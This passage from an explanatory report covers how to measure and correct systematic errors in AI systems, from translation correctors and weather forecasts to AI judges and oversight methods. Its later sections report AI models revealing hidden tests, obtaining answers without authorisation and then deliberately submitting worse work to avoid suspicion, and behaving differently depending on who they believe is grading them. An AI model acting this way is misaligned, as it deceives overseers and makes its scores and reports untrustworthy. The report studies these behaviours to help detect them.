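|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, phrase-based, English to German | 24.8 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 2017, phrase-based, English to German | 24.5 | 4.9 | 20% |
| 2018, phrase-based, English to German | 24.2 | 6.2 | 26% |
| 2017, phrase-based, German to English | 15.6 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2018, neural, English to German | 16.8 | 0.4 | 2% |

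The quality of the English-to-German phrase-based translations hardly changed over the three rounds, but the share of the error that the best corrector removed doubled. Contestants had better methods and more training examples each year, so the early results underestimated how much of the error could be corrected.

Correctors did little to improve the better translations, whether phrase-based or neural, partly because many needed no change. In 2018, a quarter of the neural translations were already perfect, compared with 15% of the phrase-based ones, and any edit to a perfect translation counts as an error. Good translations also give a corrector fewer mistakes to learn from. The table does not isolate the effect of quality, however, because the 2018 contestants had only half as many human-corrected examples for the neural system as for the phrase-based one, and the 2017 German-to-English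 texts were medical while the others were about information technology.

By 2025, both the translators and the correctors included large language models. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested six correctors on 6,000 translations from English into six languages. They scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of quality that runs roughly from 0 to 1. The best corrector raised the average score by 0.020 and the next best by 0.003, while the other four lowered it. The best one used a quality rating to choose one of several language models, which then translated the text again rather than editing the existing translation.

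Gains were largest for Icelandic, where the original translations were weaker, and Lavie and colleagues found the same relationship in earlier rounds. However, the translations came from many different systems, and the contestants used general models without training them on one system's corrected output. The results show how well a language model can improve translations from systems whose errors it has not been trained to correct. They are weaker evidence of what a deployer could achieve by learning a single system's error patterns from thousands of corrections.

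WMT (2026) dropped the correction task and asked contestants to identify translations with no errors, which users could publish without human review. A reliable detector of error-free translations would also help correctors, because they could leave those translations alone.

Correctors may still be useful when they have information the translator lacks. A contest on scientific texts translated from English into Turkish gave correctors a glossary of technical terms. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that a small model trained for the task did better than GPT-5.2, but that models followed the experts' terminology much less well than human experts did.

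Some kinds of error do not shrink as models improve. The strongest judges in Xu and colleagues' tests had no length bias to correct, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked essays much more harshly than the version it replaced, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of settling open conjectures. Developers have less reason to match a particular school's marking scale than to make answers right, so errors of that kind may remain large and easy to correct.

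### Bias and variance in reasoning models

Hägele and colleagues' *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how the composition of models' errors changes as tasks get harder and models get larger. Its name comes from an idea of one of its authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that a very intelligent AI might fail by acting inconsistently, as people often do, instead of pursuing one wrong goal. The study calls the share of error due to run-to-run variance "error-incoherence":

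error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a model picks the right option in 60% of runs and one particular wrong option in the other 40%. In the Brier-score version of the measure, bias² is 0.32 and variance is 0.48, so error-incoherence is 60%. If the model picked the same wrong option every time, error-incoherence would be zero.

Error-incoherence does not directly measure how much voting would help. In the 60% case, a vote over many runs would remove all of the error, including the part that counts as bias, because the right option is the most common one. If the model were right in only 40% of runs, error-incoherence would still be 40%, but voting would make the model wrong nearly every time.

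A fitted rule also can't correct all of the bias, because the study measures bias on each question separately. Suppose a mean squared error of 100 consists of 30 from run-to-run variance and 70 from bias, and visible features of the questions predict 20 of that 70. Averaging repeated runs can remove up to 30 and a correction based on those features up to 20, which leaves 50 that neither can remove.

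The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs. They sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned on average. The longer the reasoning, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Accuracy was also lower on the questions with longer reasoning, so the pattern could reflect difficulty rather than reasoning length.

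To separate the two, they split the runs on each question at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. A user who kept only the shorter runs would therefore get more consistent mistakes but hardly any improvement in accuracy. This comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a short argument may lead plausibly to only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can lead to any of them.

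Many services report how much text a model generated, so a deployer could ask a question several more times when the first answer required an unusually large amount of text. Raising the model's reasoning setting is a weaker remedy for inconsistency. It improved accuracy but reduced error-incoherence only slightly, and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.

Correcting errors by making several attempts and choosing among them is harder with agents. Two drafts of an answer are easy to compare, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent. The method can still be used for software repairs, because a deployer can run several attempts on separate copies of the code and keep one that passes the tests.

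Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Bias fell at similar rates in all difficulty groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error in larger models, so averaging could remove proportionately less of it. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging may therefore remain useful for hard questions even as models improve.

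In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. If agents behaved like this, then as models improved, a fixed correction would remove less error and users would have more need for checks along the way. But these networks were tiny and did only one artificial task.

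### Criticisms of the Hot Mess study

RobertM's *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that error-incoherence is a ratio and ignores how large the errors are. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors are random has higher error-incoherence than a broken model that always gives the same answer, which has zero. The size of the errors also affects how much can be corrected. If variance rises from 40% to 80% of the error while the total falls from 100 to 10, averaging can remove 40 units from the old model's error but only 8 from the new one's.

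RobertM also argues that the paper emphasised results in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Hägele and colleagues replied that it rose in two of their three main settings. But these were the experiment with tiny networks and a survey in which 11 people ranked machines, animals, people and organisations by intelligence or coherence. The researchers accepted that some of their wording overstated the implications, and now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the balance may differ in current ones.

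RobertM also objects that a small model's bias may come from lack of ability and reveal nothing about its goals. The objection weakens the study as evidence about whether future AI will pursue goals of its own. It matters less to a deployer, who can subtract a predictable error whatever caused it.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that inconsistent failures need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, or fail to look up something it needed. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before a risky decision and, separately, prompting the agent to seek more information. Whichever change prevents the failure would indicate its cause. The post predicts that the two changes would resolve most cases, but reports no experiment. Both affect what the agent knows before it decides, so a deployer could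 use them where correcting the finished output would be too late.

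## Missing truth, new conditions and errors that respond to correction

The calculations so far assume that the deployer has the correct answers for past cases, that new cases resemble old ones, and that the system's errors do not depend on how people check or use its outputs. If any of these assumptions fails, the errors may still follow a regular pattern, but the deployer cannot learn it or cannot rely on it.

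### When the labels are biased too

Australia's weather corrections inherited the biases of their reference data, and corrections fitted to human labels can likewise inherit the labelers' biases. In an invented example, an AI judge scores research reports out of 100 and rates polished writing too highly, and human reviewers do the same to a lesser degree.

| Reports | True average | AI's average | Reviewers' average | AI's average after correction |
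|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Polished | 60 | 80 | 72 | 72 |

The deployer has correctly identified polish as the condition that triggers the error, and subtracts the 8 points by which the AI's scores exceed the reviewers'. The corrected scores still contain the reviewers' own bias of 12 points. More labels from the same reviewers would only make the 8-point estimate more precise. If the reviewers had overrated polished work as much as the AI does, the deployer would have found nothing to correct.

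Human checkers can miss a large share of an AI's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that judges teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of its outputs and showed the outputs to experts, who caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings in response to the AI's, revising 21% when its output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct.

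Reviewers with these error rates would understate progress. If 200 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, they would flag 88 of those and 80 of the correct ones, or 17% of all outputs. If a better model made only 50 errors, they would flag 22 of those and 95 correct outputs, or 12%. The true error rate would have fallen by three-quarters, but the measured rate by less than a third.

Planted errors offer a partial remedy because the deployer knows the truth about them. The deployer can use them, along with some outputs known to be correct, to measure the reviewers' own error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the first case, this gives (0.168 − 0.10)/(0.44 − 0.10), or 20%, the true error rate. But the correction works only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If reviewers caught only 20% of the real errors, they would flag 12% of the outputs, and the formula would give an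 error rate of 6% instead of 20%.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Training on human feedback favours research that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive are likely to be ones people overlook. The paper infers this from how training works, without measuring it, and acknowledges that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch.

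Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

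### Checking a system with other models

Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

One approach trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, that the model will end up better than its supervisor. This is plausible if the supervisor's errors are random. A supervisor that mislabels a fifth of each kind of case still labels most of them correctly. If it mislabels every case of one kind, the strong model may learn the mistake, and so may a simple correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites earlier work in which weak models could judge stronger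 ones in some settings but failed when the gap in ability was too large.

A checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the system it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one language model can detect another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one, but on trivia questions, stronger checkers did better.

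Such checks depend on the two models making different mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Choosing a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a typed decision model, which gives probabilities without writing text, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may have come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, rather than from faults in the judges.

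Experts who can't give the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist, for instance, may not know what a patient has but can tell that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial labels to evaluate AI systems. If each question has five options and experts rule out one of the four wrong options at random, a wrong answer matches the ruled-out option a quarter of the time. An AI that picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions is therefore wrong on about 20%.

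With 400 cases, this estimate has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points from partial labels, compared with 2 points from full labels. It will also be too favourable to the AI if experts mostly rule out options that the AI would never choose.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Even accurate labels describe only the conditions in which someone collected them. If the highest temperature forecast in an archive is 35 °C, and the correction lowers it to 33 °C, the archive does not show how to correct a forecast of 40 °C. A correction that subtracts a constant gives 38 °C, while isotonic regression gives 33 °C because it applies its last fitted value to every higher forecast.

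AI weather models face a similar problem because they learn from past weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. They took the records for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 and found about 163,000 new heat records in the gridded data for 2020. The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model on ordinary days but less accurate on records. They predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

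Later work revises that conclusion. The three AI models each gave a single forecast and had learned in training to predict roughly the average of the possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average is too low on days chosen because they turned out extreme. For example, suppose the temperatures that could follow today's weather have a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecast of 38 °C is ideal, yet it is on average 3 °C too low on the days that exceed 40 °C and 4.7 °C too low on those that exceed 42 °C. The growing error is therefore not in itself evidence that the models failed to extrapolate.

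Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by outcome can mislead, and they got a consistent result when they selected cases by the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored whole ensembles on all days, which penalises false alarms as well as missed records. For heat records in 2022, forecast two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Three of the four also scored better on wind records, but the smallest scored 29% worse.

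That evidence is weaker for the most extreme events. Only 28 cases exceeded the old heat record by more than two local standard deviations. For one of the AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records came from days when no record was broken.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking of single forecasts depends on the measure. The AI models mostly missed records, while the physics-based model raised more false alarms. The differences in score came mainly from miscalibration, which a user could in principle correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same recalibration method to every model and found that AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings. But it fitted the recalibration to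 the same data it used for scoring, so a user correcting future forecasts might gain less.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical correction, ensemble MOS, to a physics-based ensemble's forecasts for 2018 and 2019, then tested it on 2022. For 39 to 45% of heat records, the temperature was above every forecast in the uncorrected ensemble. The correction reduced this to 9 to 16%, about the same as for two AI ensembles.

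The correction remained useful in record heat, but it overcorrected. Three days ahead, 48% more records occurred than the raw forecasts implied. The corrected forecasts implied 39% more records than occurred, probably because the normal distribution gives too much weight to extreme heat. The Brier score for records improved by 14%, compared with 21% and 24% for the AI ensembles. The test was also easier than the word "record" suggests, because it counted anything above the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017, so the two years of data used to fit the correction would have included some records too.

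Even for weather, the ground truth is uncertain at the extremes. One standard dataset contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases in 2022 and another contained 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when scored against one dataset, but not consistently when scored against the other. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better.

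### Recalibrated language models on new tasks

Corrections to an AI judge's confidence can fail when the judge is used on a different task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight small open models state the probability that an answer was right. The answers came from eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarising and programming. They fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 from another. They also fitted corrections on 16 answers from the new task.

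| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases where it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

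The small samples do not explain all the harm, since Platt scaling did much better with even fewer labels from the right task. But these judges had a lot of room to improve, as their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time. The best correction in the table lowered the average only to about 0.243.

Platt scaling from another task was riskier for judges that started with better scores. For four somewhat larger models, which started at 0.299, it worsened the score 55% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Sonnet result is based on only one judge and 40 answers per task.

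Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee a good correction on a new task without labels or further assumptions. In their example, a judge gives every answer the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. Without labels the two situations look identical, so any method must assign the same confidence in both and will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

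Temperature scaling can be especially harmful when it makes a model more confident. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted it on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which moves probabilities away from 50%. Calibration did not consistently improve on the new X-rays, and the models became more confident in their wrong predictions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that the method did reduce a language model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data, but only partly.

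### A report from someone with unknown motives

A weather model's errors do not depend on what readers do with the forecast. But a manager who reports a company's earnings may gain from a higher share price, and investors know this. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this situation in 2000, and *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out the equations.

In a simplified version, the manager knows the true earnings e, adds a bias b, and reports r = e + b. The manager chooses b to maximise

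x × price − cb²/2

Here x is how much the manager gains from a higher price (it can be negative), and c determines how much the manager loses by biasing the report. If investors raise the price by β for each unit of reported earnings, the manager's best choice of bias is b = βx/c.

Investors who know the motive x can work out the bias and subtract it, which recovers the truth exactly. If they know only how motives vary between managers, some information is lost. Suppose true earnings and the bias are independent and each has a variance of 100. Half the variation in reports then comes from bias, so the best estimate gives a report half weight:

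estimate = average truth + ½ × (report − average report)

error variance = (100 × 100)/(100 + 100) = 50

If earnings average 50, the bias averages 10, and a manager reports 80, the estimate of earnings is 50 + ½ × (80 − 60) = 60. An investor who knew that this manager's bias was exactly 10 would conclude that earnings were 70. Reports from other managers cannot reduce the error variance below 50, because they don't reveal this manager's motive. After new US rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about managers' pay, share prices at the affected companies responded more strongly to earnings reports, as the model predicts.

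Random error with a variance of 100 would do the same damage, but a motivated bias, unlike random error, changes in response to the correction. In this example, the variance of x/c is 400. If investors took reports at face value (β = 1), the bias would have a variance of 400, and a regression on past reports would give them a weight of only 0.2. Once investors used that weight, managers would gain less from bias, and its variance would fall to 16. The right weight would then be 0.86. A weight of ½ is the only one that is still correct after managers respond to it.

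### Optimising against a corrected score

A deployed AI model with fixed parameters does not change when a user starts subtracting 10 points from its scores. But people can choose or train models to score well after a correction, and doing so exploits any errors the correction has missed.

This can happen by accident. Suppose 100 chatbots have corrected scores equal to their true quality plus a leftover error, and quality and error each have a variance of 100. The error averages zero, so the scores are right on average. But the highest score will be about 35 points above average, and half of that lead will come from error, so the top chatbot will look about 18 points better than it is.

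Developers can also exploit the errors deliberately. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program giving the same text in reply to every instruction achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval, even after the correction for length. The text exploited a weakness unrelated to length by imitating the layout of the judge's prompt.

More recent models sometimes game their tests without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the right answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Revealing hidden tests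 raises a score and submitting a worse solution lowers it, so a user who doesn't know which is happening can't tell whether to adjust the score down or up.

### Training that makes models side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training makes models more likely to do what they believe a grader rewards. When the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and one that only pursues a high score can behave identically, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

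The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

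| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, and in tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when two of these other authorities disagreed.

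The study shows that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about who is checking. It does not show how often current products behave this way, because it covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not finished products. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

The errors a deployer measures in a test may therefore differ from the errors in use. If an AI overstates its progress in 2% of reports when it expects someone to check them and in 15% otherwise, a correction based on the checked reports will be far too small for the others. More test cases would only give a more precise estimate of the 2% rate.

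### Audits, outcomes and retraining

Random audits can reduce this problem. If the deployer randomly selects cases to check after the AI has finished them, the checked cases come from normal use and the AI cannot identify them in advance. The deployer can then use the errors found in these cases to fit the correction.

Audits can also discourage bias if errors have consequences, such as lost business for the supplier. In the earnings model, doubling the cost of bias reduces the error variance from 50 to about 32. But audits can miss rare errors. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one. If reviewers catch only 44% of the errors they see, as in the *EduPanel* test, the chance of finding at least one falls to 36%.

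Overseers can also wait and check an AI's answers against what happens, such as whether a forecast event occurs or a research finding holds up in later experiments. These outcomes do not depend on whether the answer looked convincing to a reviewer. But they may come only after the provider has replaced the model, and some never come. For example, a foundation that rejects a proposal on an AI's advice will not find out whether the project would have succeeded.

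The developer has more options, because it can retrain the model and inspect its internal workings. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reported an early method for reducing "scheming", in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders reward. Internal monitoring can provide evidence that is missing from the model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

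Developers and outside auditors also need to know whether their methods would catch a model that hides its aims. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scores it and to conceal that it does so. As with planted errors, auditors can test their methods on this model because they already know the right answer.
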